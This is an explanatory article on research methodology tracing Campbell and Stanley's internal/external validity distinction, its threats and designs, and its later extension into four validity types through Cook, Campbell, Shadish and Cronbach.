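# Internal and external validity: Campbell and Stanley's distinction and its later extensions

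## The 1963 distinction between internal and external validity

Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that the treatment caused the difference observed in that study. External validity is how well the study supports the claim that the effect holds for other people, settings, treatments or measures. A trial of a reading course can have high internal validity but low external validity if it shows that the course raised scores in one school, but the course might have no effect in another.

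The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew the distinction in a 1957 article, "Factors relevant to the validity of experiments in social settings". Campbell and Stanley (1963) used it in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* to survey 16 research designs, which they checked against 12 threats to validity. They wrote for a handbook of research on teaching, so their examples involve pupils and classrooms. Later authors expanded the two types of validity to four, and researchers who evaluate AI systems have since adopted the terms.

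### Treatments, groups and notation

The treatment is whatever the experimenter varies to see its effect. The effect is the difference between what happened to the people who got the treatment and what would have happened to them without it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) point out in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* that nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers therefore need a substitute, usually a control group of people who go without the treatment and are measured in the same way.

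How well a control group shows what would have happened without the treatment depends on how people ended up in it. Under random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. A quasi-experiment tests the effect of a treatment without random assignment. For example, a researcher might compare children whose parents volunteered them for a remedial programme with children whose parents did not. The parents who volunteered their children may also own more books and read aloud more, so their children might have done better even without the programme.

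Random assignment is easy to confuse with random sampling, in which chance decides which members of a population enter the study. Campbell and Stanley imagine a scientist who draws 100 names at random from a lecture class of 250 and gets all 100 students into the laboratory. The scientist can then generalize statistically, but only to the students who took one educational psychology course at one teachers' college in 1961. Most laboratory experimenters skip random sampling and instead take volunteers, whom they then randomly assign to groups. The volunteers may be unusual, but chance spreads their unusual traits over both groups, so the comparison between the groups is still valid.

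An interaction occurs when a treatment's effect changes in size or direction with some other factor. For example, if group discussion works better than lecturing for teachers who improvise but worse for teachers who prepare every word, then teaching method and type of teacher interact.

Most of the designs can be drawn with three letters: X for exposure to the treatment, O for an observation or measurement, and R for random assignment. Each row is one group, and time runs from left to right. A dashed line between two rows means that participants were not randomly assigned to those groups.

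### Why Campbell drew the distinction

In 1986 Campbell explained how the distinction arose. In the 1950s the teaching of experimental method relied heavily on the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had made random assignment central to it, and students concluded that randomization dealt with every threat to validity (a specific reason why an inference from a study may be wrong). Campbell wanted a name for the threats that randomization did not deal with, and he chose "external validity." The internal threats were then, by default, the ones that it did.

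Shadish and colleagues repeat this recollection in a note to their second chapter, *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, but add that it cannot be literally true, because Campbell's internal list included the loss of participants during a study, which random assignment does not prevent. Campbell was one of the three authors, so he was partly correcting himself. They still find the recollection a useful guide to what he had in mind, and it fits what he had written much earlier. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) traced the external threats to complaints that psychologists had made in 1939 and 1949 about properly controlled experiments that began with a pretest. The results of such experiments could be soundly generalized to other pretested people, but few people outside experiments have been pretested.

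The 1963 chapter phrases both types of validity as questions. The question for internal validity is "Did in fact the experimental treatments make a difference in this specific experimental instance?" The question for external validity is "To what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables can this effect be generalized?" In the 1957 article, the external validity question covered only "populations, settings, and variables". The longer wording makes explicit that one also generalizes to different versions of the reading course and different reading tests.

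### The twelve threats

Eight of the threats bear on internal validity:

1. History: some other event between the first and second measurement produces the change.
2. Maturation: participants grow older, hungrier or more tired as time passes.
3. Testing: taking a test once changes the score on the next one.
4. Instrumentation: the measuring instrument shifts, or the people doing the scoring do.
5. Statistical regression: a group picked for its extreme scores drifts back towards the average.
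6. Selection: the groups already differed before the treatment.
7. Experimental mortality: different kinds of people drop out of the different groups.
8. Selection-maturation interaction: the groups were already changing at different rates.

The other four bear on external validity:

9. Interaction of testing and treatment: a pretest makes people more or less responsive to the treatment.
10. Interaction of selection and treatment: the treatment works differently on the kind of people who got into the study.
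11. Reactive arrangements: people respond to being in an experiment as well as to the treatment.
12. Multiple-treatment interference: earlier treatments leave traces that alter the effect of later ones.

The eighth threat is a threat to internal validity, despite having "interaction" in its name, because the interaction is between selection and maturation and does not involve the treatment.

The list was always meant to be open to additions. By 1969 Campbell had nine threats to internal validity, having added the instability of measurements, and six to external validity. He also held that the mere possibility of another explanation does not invalidate a study. The rival explanation has to be plausible and better supported than the treatment effect it would replace.

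### What a control group removes

Campbell and Stanley introduce most of the internal threats through a design they present as a bad example, the one-group pretest-posttest design:

```
O1   X   O2
```

Suppose a researcher measures a group, applies a treatment, measures the group again and attributes the difference to the treatment. Campbell and Stanley illustrate the problem of history, meaning outside events between the two measurements, with a 1940 classroom study in which students read Nazi propaganda. France fell while they were reading it, and that probably changed their attitudes more than the reading did. Campbell and Stanley acknowledge in a footnote that the actual study had a comparison group. Taking the first test can also affect scores on the second. People new to intelligence tests gain as much as three to five IQ points on average the second time, without any coaching. And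 if the measurements are essays, the markers' standards may have changed in between.

Regression to the mean gets the longest treatment, because even students with advanced statistical training kept missing it. The chapter uses made-up scores for a whole population in which nothing changes: the mean is 10 on both tests, the spread is the same, and the two tests correlate at .50. Now take only the pupils who scored 7 on the pretest, as a remedial programme might. Because the spread is equal, their expected second score is the mean plus the correlation times their distance from the mean:

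10 + 0.50 × (7 − 10) = 8.5

These pupils have gained a point and a half without being taught anything. Pupils who scored 7 on the *posttest* also averaged 8.5 on the pretest, so a researcher who started from the posttest would find a decline in the same data. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck, which does not reliably repeat. But test error is only one source of the problem, which appears with any two measures that correlate imperfectly. Height and weight are both easy to measure accurately, for example, but the tallest person in a room is often not the heaviest.

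Campbell later found a real case in Connecticut, where the governor ordered a severe crackdown on speeding after a record number of traffic deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 in a year, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. But a governor is most likely to crack down right after an exceptionally bad year, and the next year tends to be better even without a crackdown. Over a longer run of years, the drop was only slightly larger than several others. Campbell attributed at least part of it to regression to the mean, though he eventually concluded that the crackdown had some benefit.

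The remedy is to add a second group and let chance decide who goes where:

```
R   O1   X   O2
R   O3        O4
```

The researcher now compares two gains, O2 − O1 and O4 − O3. The fall of France would have reached both groups, both age at the same rate, and both take a first test, so history, maturation and testing affect the two gains equally. Regression does too, provided that the researcher selects the extreme scorers first and then randomly assigns them to the groups. Random assignment also rules out selection, except for chance differences between the groups, whose likely size can be calculated.

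A control group would not be enough without random assignment. For example, school systems that do not require their teachers to have a bachelor's degree could serve as a control group of sorts for systems that do, but the two groups could differ in many other ways.

Even the randomized version has to be run carefully. If all the treated pupils sit in one session and all the control pupils in another, an event in one session, such as a fire across the street or a loud joke, becomes a rival explanation. Observers who know which pupils got the treatment may score them differently. The design's weak point is mortality, the loss of participants from the groups. Campbell and Stanley write that the design neatly controls all seven rival explanations covered so far, which seems generous in the case of mortality. If the treatment means attending extra sessions and the researcher drops everyone who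 missed them, the treated group shrinks to the healthy and the conscientious. Campbell and Stanley recommend keeping everyone who took both tests, including those who never got the treatment, and accepting that the effect will look smaller. People who leave before the second test remain a problem, though the researcher can partly check for it by looking at how the leavers in each group scored on the pretest. Shadish, Cook and Campbell wrote in 2002 that random assignment does not control differential dropout.

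### Main effects and interactions

The chapter also distinguishes the two lists in terms of the analysis of variance. Internal threats act as main effects, which can change scores with or without the treatment, while external threats are interactions between the treatment and some other factor.

Let *e* be the effect of the treatment and *b* the change due to everything else, such as outside events, growing older and practice on the test. The treated group gains *e* + *b*, the control group gains *b*, and subtraction leaves *e*. Suppose that taking a pretest changes how strongly people respond to the treatment, by an amount *d*. The treated group then gains *e* + *d* + *b*, the control group still gains *b*, and subtraction leaves *e* + *d*. Because everyone in the study took the pretest, researchers cannot separate *e* from *d*, so the result is correct for pretested people but may be wrong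 for others.

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to separate them in 1949. The Solomon four-group design repeats the randomized comparison with two more groups that skip the pretest:

```
R   O1   X   O2
R   O3        O4
R         X   O5
R              O6
```

The analysis sets the pretest scores aside and arranges the four posttest averages in a square. The numbers here are invented.

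| | Treatment | No treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretested | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| Unpretested | 65 | 55 | 10 |

The treatment adds 4 points with a pretest and 10 without one, so the interaction is 6 points. The column averages are 64.5 and 57.5, which gives a main effect of 7, but the effect is not 7 points for either pretested or unpretested participants. The pretest alone raises untreated people's scores from 55 to 60, so they may learn from it some of what the treatment teaches. A researcher who had run only the two pretested groups would have reported an effect of 4. That finding would have been internally valid, but it would have understated the treatment's effect for anyone planning to use it without a pretest.

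Psychologists at the time worried mostly about the opposite case, in which a pretest makes the treatment look more effective. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience that takes a 100-item test of anti-Semitism and then watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice. Without the test, some viewers might have enjoyed the love story and missed the message. The published evidence did not support this worry, though the example is convincing. Nine of the reports they cite found no interaction between pretest and treatment. In the two exceptions, the pretest weakened the treatment's effect: it made spelling lessons less effective in Solomon's own study and films less persuasive in the other. The spelling result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Solomon taught each group in a single session, and elsewhere in the chapter they deny that his study was a true experiment for that reason.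 They still wanted researchers to avoid the interaction where possible, but they did not want everyone to run four groups. The bottom two groups alone, randomized and never pretested, avoid the problem with less than half the effort, and they call this design greatly underused.

Some interactions limit generalization more than others. In the invented table, the treatment helps in both rows, only by different amounts, so it is fairly safe to expect it to help in a new setting. Generalizing is much riskier when the direction of the effect reverses. An experimenter who varies one factor while holding a second at its lowest level may correctly find that the first does harm, and never learn that it does good when the second is at its highest level.

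### Generalizing beyond the study

No design removes the threats to external validity the way a control group removes the threat of history. Campbell and Stanley base this on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's argument that no amount of past experience logically guarantees the next case. Problems of internal validity can be solved within the logic of probability, but generalizing always means extrapolating to cases outside the sample. Strictly, an experiment demonstrates its effect only for the conditions both groups shared, including the participants' ages, the historical moment, the barometric pressure and the position of the stars.

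Researchers don't worry about the stars, but Campbell and Stanley point out that this confidence rests on a guess about which laws hold. Researchers on teaching assume that the earth's magnetic field makes no difference and that a pretest might. Someone experimenting on iron bars would assume the opposite, because weighing a bar beforehand has never been known to change it, while its orientation in a magnetic field could ruin the result. The list of threats to external validity is therefore a list of guesses about what tends to interact with treatments, and it should change as a field gains experience.

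The particular guesses rest on a general assumption that Campbell and Stanley call the "stickiness" of nature. The closer two events are in time, space and measured value on any dimension, the more they tend to follow the same laws. Campbell and Stanley therefore advise making an experiment as similar to the conditions in which its results will be applied as internal validity allows. The assumption is itself a generalization from experience, so it does not solve Hume's problem of induction, and they do not claim that it does. It also leaves open which dimensions matter most, and the obvious ones may be the wrong ones.

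In Campbell and Stanley's example, nine school systems refuse to take part in an experiment on teaching and a tenth accepts. The tenth may be similar to the rest in average IQ, but its staff almost certainly have higher morale, less fear of inspection and more zeal for improvement. If these differences simply raise every pupil's score, they don't bias the comparison, because they raise the treated and control groups equally. But if zealous teachers make the new method work better than ordinary teachers would, the experiment will overstate how well it works elsewhere. Random assignment inside the school does not prevent this. Campbell and Stanley suggest that researchers report how many schools refused and of what kind, and that they study fewer pupils in each of more schools. Beyond that, people find out how far a result extends "piece by piece", by trying it elsewhere.

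Campbell and Stanley rank internal validity first because it is the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, whereas the question of external validity can never be completely answered. They still consider external validity necessary, especially in research on teaching, where the aim is to use the result in real classrooms, and their ideal is a design strong in both. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, later disputed their ranking.

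Campbell and Stanley thought a study could sometimes have both internal and external validity. In a 1958 study by Page, 74 teachers in 12 school systems rolled a specially marked die to decide which pupils got written comments on an ordinary exam. The next ordinary exam served as the posttest, and it showed that the comments helped. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils knew about the experiment. Few treatments are so easy to hide, since most teaching is given to a whole class at once. More often, a feature that helps one kind of validity hurts the other. A pretest lets the researcher check who dropped out, but it limits the finding to people who have taken a pretest. Sending a random half of a class to another room with an unfamiliar teacher makes the comparison fair, but it leaves the pupils wondering what is going on.

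## From two validity types to four

Campbell and Stanley listed four threats to external validity. In 1968 the education researchers Glenn Bracht and Gene Glass published an article that added others. Shadish and colleagues write that Bracht and Glass thought Campbell and Stanley had overlooked these threats. *External Validity*, a University of Connecticut teaching page that draws on the article and a later textbook, lists twelve threats in two groups.

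Two of the twelve threats concern population validity, which is whether a result generalizes to other people. Researchers usually study people who are easy to reach and then generalize to a wider group, and a treatment may also work differently on people of another age or ability. The other ten concern ecological validity, which is whether the result holds under other conditions. Some of these, such as the effect of a pretest, were already on the 1963 list. The rest include the possibility that a treatment works only because it is new, or that its benefit shows up on an essay test but not on a multiple-choice one.

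The longer list put different kinds of problems under one heading. Suppose a new way of teaching spelling works with fifth graders in a rural school. One critic doubts that it would work with third graders in a city. Another suspects that the pupils were responding to the novelty, and that any new method would have worked as well. Only the second critic disputes the researcher's explanation of why the pupils' spelling improved.

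Internal validity also covered two different kinds of problem. A difference between two groups may be due to chance, or it may be real but caused by something other than the treatment. By 1969 Campbell had listed the instability of measurements alongside history and maturation, although researchers need statistics to deal with instability and mostly need a good comparison group to deal with the other two.

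### The two cuts of 1979

In their 1979 book *Quasi-Experimentation*, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell split each type in two, separating statistical conclusion validity from internal validity, and construct validity from external validity. Each of the four types concerns a different question, shown here for a trial of a reading course.

| Type | Question | A doubt about the reading course |
|---|---|---|
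| Statistical conclusion validity | Do treatment and outcome vary together? | The gap in scores could be chance. |
| Internal validity | Is the link causal? | The pupils who took the course were already better readers. |
| Construct validity | What should the cause and effect be called? | The pupils gained from extra attention, whatever the course taught. |
| External validity | Where else does the link hold? | The course might fail in another school. |

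The order makes sense because a difference must exist before it needs explaining. But answering one question well does not settle the next. A researcher can show that the course raised scores and still be wrong about which part of it raised them.

Cook and Campbell separated construct from external validity partly for a reason they left unstated. Writing with Shadish, they recall that it was mostly to make a very long list of threats easier to remember. They also kept internal validity first, while admitting that their argument for this was partly circular. People run experiments to test causes, so a book about experiments will naturally put causal claims first.

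### Statistical conclusion validity

Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support a claim about whether, and how much, treatment and outcome vary together. Researchers can mistakenly conclude that the two are related, or fail to detect a real relationship. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists.

Suppose a reading course truly raises scores by 5 points, or half a standard deviation, on a test where the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) is 10 points. A researcher randomly assigns 20 pupils to the course and 20 to ordinary lessons. By the usual convention, the difference between the two groups' average scores is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

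The difference between the two group averages would vary from one such trial to the next. Its typical variation, called the standard error, is:

10 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.2 points

To be significant, the observed difference has to be about twice the standard error, or 6.4 points. But the true effect is only 5 points, so most trials of this size will miss it. The power is about 34%. With 64 pupils in each group, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and a difference of 3.5 points is enough. The power then rises to about 80%, which is a common target.

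Even a significant result from the small trial can mislead. The observed difference must be at least about 6.4 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction will overstate the true effect. If the researcher observes exactly 5 points, the result is not significant, and a careless reader may conclude that the course does nothing. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −1.4 to 11.4 points, so the course could be slightly harmful or very good. Shadish, Cook and Campbell therefore prefer researchers to report the size of the effect and its interval first. The problem was common. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* cites a 1989 review by Kazdin and Bass, who found that most studies comparing two psychotherapies had very low power.

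Researchers can also find effects that don't exist by running many tests. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher checks it against 20 independent outcomes at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 outcomes it is about 92%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real effects harder to detect.

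Random assignment solves neither problem, because it does not make chance differences small. Researchers can reduce the variation by recruiting very similar pupils, but they then learn less about everyone else.

### Internal validity and the three tests of a threat

After finding a reliable difference, a researcher next asks what caused it. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* illustrates this with WIC, a US federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and their young children. In a hypothetical quasi-experiment, women eligible for WIC have better pregnancy outcomes than a control group of ineligible women. A critic objects that history, meaning another event or programme at the same time, could explain the difference.

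The history objection is too vague to assess until the critic names an outside event that could have caused the result. A good candidate is food stamps, another federal programme, which helps poor families buy food.

The critic then needs a reason to think the threat is plausible, not just possible. Food stamps could account for the difference only if one group was more likely to receive them. The two programmes have similar eligibility rules, so the women eligible for WIC were probably more likely to receive food stamps.

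Finally, the threat has to produce an effect in the same direction as the one observed. The food stamps objection passes this test as well as the first two, because food stamps could improve a mother's nutrition and thereby her pregnancy, which could explain some or all of the benefit that the researcher attributes to WIC.

Many objections fail the last test because the bias they propose runs opposite to the observed effect. Suppose the women in the control group were ineligible for WIC because they earned more. Better-off mothers tend to be healthier, so this difference would make WIC look less effective than it is and cannot explain why the WIC mothers did better. Shadish and colleagues give a similar case, in which the healthiest mothers are the most likely to drop out of a treatment, yet the treated group still does better than the control group.

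A researcher who anticipates the food-stamp problem can ask each woman whether she receives them. But the 2002 book urges caution in using such answers to adjust the results statistically, because a full adjustment requires perfect measurement and complete knowledge of how the rival cause works. It favors dealing with threats through the design of the study, for example by comparing only women who receive food stamps.

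Researchers also have to apply the tests to each study separately. The launch of the children's television show *Sesame Street* was a serious rival explanation for the results of early education experiments in the 1970s, but it would be an absurd explanation for the results of a programme to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well the concrete things studied match the general terms used to describe them. Someone assigned to psychotherapy gets conversations with a therapist, but also regular appointments, a bill and a room with framed degrees on the wall. A good experiment can show that this package helped, but a researcher who credits the conversations is making a further claim.

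The term "construct validity" came from psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. It distinguished four types of validity, of which only construct validity shares a name with one of Cook and Campbell's four. Two of its members, Meehl and Lee Cronbach, who later challenged Campbell and Stanley, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

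Their main example is a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But someone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other interpretations, such as that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also dread failing.

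Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. The scores correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result proves that the test measures anxiety, and there is no perfect measure of anxiety to check it against, so the case for the test depends on whether the whole pattern fits what psychologists believe about anxiety.

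Experimenters often measured outcomes with psychological tests, so the same question arose for them. Shadish and colleagues explain that Cook and Campbell recognized this in 1979 and extended the question to treatments, because a researcher can misname a cause as easily as an effect.

The best-known example is a set of lighting experiments at the Hawthorne telephone equipment factory near Chicago, which began in 1924. In the usual story, the workers' output rose whenever the experimenters changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it. Shadish and colleagues use the case to show that researchers can be right that a treatment had an effect but wrong about what to call it. The experimenters first took lighting to be the cause, and later researchers attributed the effect to the conspicuous presence of observers. "Hawthorne effect" now refers to people changing their behaviour because they know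 someone is studying them.

The story has not held up well. The 2002 book noted in its third chapter that several researchers had questioned it. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, the economists Levitt and List (2009) then analysed the original data, which most people thought had been destroyed. Every lighting change took effect on a Monday, and output rose on those Mondays. But it rose in the same way on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because output was always very low on Saturdays. In the second round of experiments, the lighting changed in only one of three rooms, but output also rose in the other two, though less in one of them.

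Levitt and List called the standard descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", but they did find hints of a subtler effect. In one analysis, output was 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were under way, and it responded more to the experimenters' changes in light than to natural ones. The published version of the paper (Levitt and List, 2011) reached the same mixed conclusion. If they are right, Hawthorne is a poor example of a misnamed cause, because output barely varied with changes in lighting and there was little effect to explain.

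R. Feldman's 1968 experiment is a better example, though its problem was the name of the outcome. Feldman tested whether people in Boston, Athens and Paris cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, using five measures of cooperation. The treatment affected giving directions and posting a lost letter differently from the three measures that gave people a chance to cheat, such as overcharging a taxi passenger. Feldman had to divide cooperation into doing small favours and passing up money. With only one measure, the result would have seemed to apply to cooperation in general, and nobody would have noticed the problem.

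### Where the 1979 boundaries ran

In the 1979 scheme, construct validity mainly concerned the treatments and outcomes studied, and external validity concerned generalizing to and across populations of persons, settings and times. Generalizing *to* a population means, for example, drawing conclusions about all teachers from a sample of them, while generalizing *across* populations means asking whether the effect holds for both new and experienced teachers.

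Cook and Campbell knew that people and settings need accurate names too. They wrote that "all aspects of the research require naming samples in generalizable terms", but they concentrated on causes and effects because experiments exist to test causal claims. As a result, some problems did not clearly belong to one validity type. Shadish and colleagues describe a study of "disadvantaged" workers that also included highly skilled people who had just lost their jobs. The inaccurate name suggested a problem of construct validity, but because it described people, the 1979 scheme suggested external validity. Some readers also took the emphasis on causes and effects to mean that describing people and settings was trivial.

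Even Cook and Campbell's later accounts of the boundary differ. The second chapter of the 2002 book describes external validity in 1979 as covering only persons and settings. The final chapter adds that the 1979 list of threats also put generalizing across causes and effects under external validity. The 2002 book redrew this boundary.

The boundary between internal and construct validity was also hard to place. The 1979 list of internal threats included four that arise because people know what the other group is getting. Staff may give the control group extra help to compensate, or members of the control group may obtain the treatment themselves, give up in resentment, or try to outdo the treated group. In one education experiment, teachers in the control group had reason to work unusually hard, because outside contractors were teaching the treated pupils and, if successful, might take over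 the teachers' jobs.

The 2002 book counts all four as threats to construct validity because none would happen without the treatment, unlike an outside event or the pupils' growing older. When they occur, the two conditions the experiment compares are not the two the researcher describes. They can also distort the comparison, which is a good reason to list them under internal validity.

### Validity in test theory

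Test theorists meanwhile developed a different meaning of "validity". Employers and schools use tests to make decisions about people, and the professional standards for tests became part of ethical codes and of US Supreme Court cases about alleged misuse. Shadish and colleagues trace how test theorists moved from asking whether an interpretation of a score was true to asking whether a use of the score was justified. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement about "the adequacy and appropriateness of inferences and actions based on test scores". He also wanted validation to cover the social consequences of using a test, including whether they were fair.

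Shadish, Cook and Campbell agree that people should ask these questions, but they object to calling the answers validity. Suppose an employer hires someone on the basis of a test, and the new employee later assaults a subordinate. The hiring and the assault are events, which are neither true nor false. The claim that the test predicts good conduct can be false, but the older definition already covers that claim. They also worry that if validity depends on whether consequences are just, people with political power will decide what counts as valid. Messick denied wanting this, but they point to a later writer who cited him to support judging evaluations by their social consequences.

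The two sides will often agree about a particular test. Some immigrants to the United States scored low on intelligence tests because they did not know the language or the culture, and were labelled "retarded" as a result. Shadish, Cook and Campbell would call the label wrong regardless of its consequences, and treat the harm it does as a separate reason to stop using the test that way. Messick would make the harm part of the case against the test's validity. The disagreement matters more when a test measures exactly what its makers say it does but an employer uses it unfairly. Shadish, Cook and Campbell would call the interpretation of the scores valid and the use wrong, while Messick would count the unfair use against the test's validity.

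The 1999 edition of the professional standards narrowed the gap by dropping actions from its definition of validity. It describes validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the score interpretations that a proposed use requires.

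## Cronbach's challenge and the 2002 revision

Lee Cronbach helped develop the idea of construct validity in the 1950s, but he disagreed with what Campbell and his colleagues meant by internal validity. In his 1982 book, *Designing Evaluations of Educational and Social Programs*, he argued that applying findings to new cases matters most, because people usually read an evaluation to decide what to do somewhere else. In 2002, Shadish, Cook and Campbell rejected his main objection but used his ideas to redefine two of their four validity types.

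### Units, treatments, observations and settings

Cronbach described a study by four elements: the units that receive the treatment (usually people), the treatments, the observations researchers make, and the settings. One example in the 2002 book comes from *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Preoperative Patient Education*, in which Fortin and Kirouac (1976) tested a short course at a single Montreal hospital. Several nurses gave patients a tour and taught them basic facts about surgery, 15 to 20 days before elective operations on the abdomen or chest. The ten outcome measures included a scale of daily activities and a count of the painkillers patients used.

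In Shadish and colleagues' notation, utos stands for what the researchers studied, UTOS for what their question is about, and *UTOS ("star-UTOS") for what they did not directly observe. The last column below gives an invented case in which the director of an outpatient clinic reads about the trial and wonders whether a support group would help people starting chemotherapy.

| Element | Studied (utos) | Asked about (UTOS) | Not observed (*UTOS) |
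|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Patients awaiting abdominal or chest surgery | Surgical patients | People starting chemotherapy |
| Treatment | The nurses' tour and lesson | Patient education | A support group run by former patients |
| Observations | Ten measures, such as painkiller use | Physical recovery | Anxiety |
| Setting | One Montreal hospital | Hospitals | An outpatient clinic |

The last two columns can overlap. Someone awaiting a knee replacement in a small rural hospital is a surgical patient, so the question covers that person, but the trial included nobody like that. Cronbach did not always define UTOS and *UTOS consistently, and Shadish and colleagues admit in a footnote that they simplify his definitions. For example, he always capitalized the S for settings, so the all-lower-case "utos" is not his.

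In this notation, Campbell and Cronbach used "internal validity" for different inferences. Cook and Shadish (1994) explain in *Social Experiments* that Campbell's internal validity concerns only the link between t and o, which here means whether this course changed these measures in these patients. Cronbach used the term for the whole step from utos to UTOS, which here means whether patient education helps surgical patients recover in hospitals. He kept "external validity" for the further step to *UTOS. Doubt that one Montreal hospital can represent hospitals in general is therefore a question of external validity for Campbell but internal validity for Cronbach.

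### Is a local cause worth knowing?

Cronbach thought that Campbell's version of internal validity applied only to "trivial, past-tense, and local statements". Such statements are only reports that somebody once did something, under conditions nobody has fully described, and that a certain result followed. Cronbach saw no point in calling that a cause. He thought that researchers identify a cause gradually, over many experiments, as they learn which of its features matter. Arie Kruglanski and Moshe Kroy had made a related argument in 1976, that a strictly specific conclusion is impossible. Even calling the nurses' lesson "education", for example, puts it in a general category.

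Cronbach also had a practical argument. Scholars demand strong evidence before they accept that a relationship is causal, but in his experience many people who shape policy would accept more doubt about the cause in return for knowing more about where a result applies. He thought it parochial of Campbell to rank internal validity above external validity. Cook and Shadish write that Eleanor Chelimsky refuted Cronbach's view of policymakers in 1987 with evidence from the US federal government, but that nobody had yet studied state or local officials, whom it may fit better.

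Researchers face this choice when they design trials. They often wait to randomize until people have agreed to accept either condition, because fewer then refuse the one they get. But this leaves a study made up largely of people who don't much mind which treatment they receive. If a treatment works partly because people believe in it, the result may not hold for people who actively want it. As a partial remedy, Cook and Shadish mention running a quasi-experiment alongside the trial with people who chose their own treatment.

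Shadish, Cook and Campbell defend internal validity in the final chapter of their book. They first argue that researchers can identify a cause before they name it correctly. Behaviourist psychologists found many causal relationships that later psychologists redescribed in cognitive terms, and the relationships still held under the new descriptions.

Shadish and colleagues also point out that courts infer causes from single cases. A jury can decide that a first-time defendant caused a death, and judges often exclude a defendant's criminal history. This argument is weaker than it looks, because jurors already know a great deal about what kills people. Shadish and colleagues accept that experimenters rely on earlier knowledge too, but if that knowledge settled the result, nobody would need to run the experiment. People can also experiment with no theory at all. The physicist George Darwin used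 to recommend an occasional crazy experiment, such as playing the trumpet to tulips every morning for a month. If the tulips responded, the experimenter would still have to work out whether the trumpet was the reason.

Their best reply to Cronbach, who treated internal validity as part of reproducibility, is that researchers can reproduce a wrong causal conclusion. Suppose ten hospitals let patients choose whether to take the nurses' course, and the healthier patients choose it every time. All ten hospitals will find that the course-takers recover faster, even if the course does nothing. Cronbach held that "suitable controls" reduce such doubts. But to choose suitable controls, researchers need to know what could have produced a false result. They can use Campbell's list of internal threats to identify those causes.

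The replies show that researchers can't avoid asking whether the treatment caused the difference, but not that the answer is worth much by itself. One of the book's examples supports both sides. In the 1990s, a Boston team led by Judah Folkman reported that a drug called endostatin shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drugs from his laboratory, until they visited it and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug. Folkman's claim was correct before anyone knew which details mattered, as Shadish, Cook and Campbell would expect. But other researchers could do little with the claim until they learned those details, which was Cronbach's point.

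Cronbach also doubted that many effects stay the same across people and settings. Shadish and colleagues reply that some effects are dependable enough to use, and that others depend on simple conditions. For example, they say smaller classes raise achievement only if the reduction is sizable and brings the class below 20 pupils.

### What the 2002 authors conceded

In the 1979 scheme, construct validity dealt mainly with treatments and outcomes, and external validity with people and settings. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, the second chapter of their book, Shadish, Cook and Campbell write that they changed both definitions to accommodate Cronbach. Both types now cover all four of his elements, but construct validity is about naming what the researchers studied, while external validity is about whether the effect varies.

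Suppose that in the Montreal trial the facts about surgery helped patients but the tour did not. "Patient education" would then be too broad a name for the cause, and "informational patient education" would fit better. This is a problem of construct validity. External validity covers whether the course helps men as much as women and whether it would work in another city. Researchers can compare men and women within the trial, so external validity in the 2002 sense is broader than Cronbach's step to unstudied cases. Under the new division, the misnaming of the "disadvantaged" workers is also clearly a problem of construct validity.

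The two tasks still affect each other. If a course helps the women in a trial more than the men, and the women are also younger, the researcher knows that the effect varies but not whether it varies with sex or with age.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell also define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, so it is a property of conclusions rather than designs, and it comes in degrees. They open the chapter with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from people about when to start and stop. The horse did tap out the answers, but the inference that it could do arithmetic was false.

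Strictly speaking, then, nobody should call a randomized trial "internally valid", though the three authors admit sometimes doing so for convenience. A randomized trial can still lead to a wrong causal claim if people drop out or the researcher uses the wrong statistics. PEDro, a database that rates clinical trials, credits the Montreal trial with random assignment and with assessors who did not know which patients had taken the course, but not with concealing upcoming assignments or having comparable groups at the start. Staff who can see the next assignment may steer healthier patients into the course, so a critic has some reason to doubt even the local causal claim.

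The same choice of method can also strengthen one inference and weaken another. A researcher who trains every nurse to give the same lesson can say more clearly what the treatment was, but learns less about hospitals where nurses would teach in their own way.

By 2002 the same labels had carried several meanings:

| Source | Internal validity | Construct validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|---|
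| Campbell and Stanley, 1963 | Did the treatment make a difference in this experiment? | No separate type | To what people, settings, treatments and measures does the effect generalize? |
| Cook and Campbell, 1979 | Is the link between treatment and outcome causal? | What should the cause and effect be called? | Does the effect generalize to and across people, settings and times? |
| Cronbach, 1982 | Does the conclusion hold for what the question is about (UTOS)? | No separate type | Does it hold for cases outside the study (*UTOS)? |
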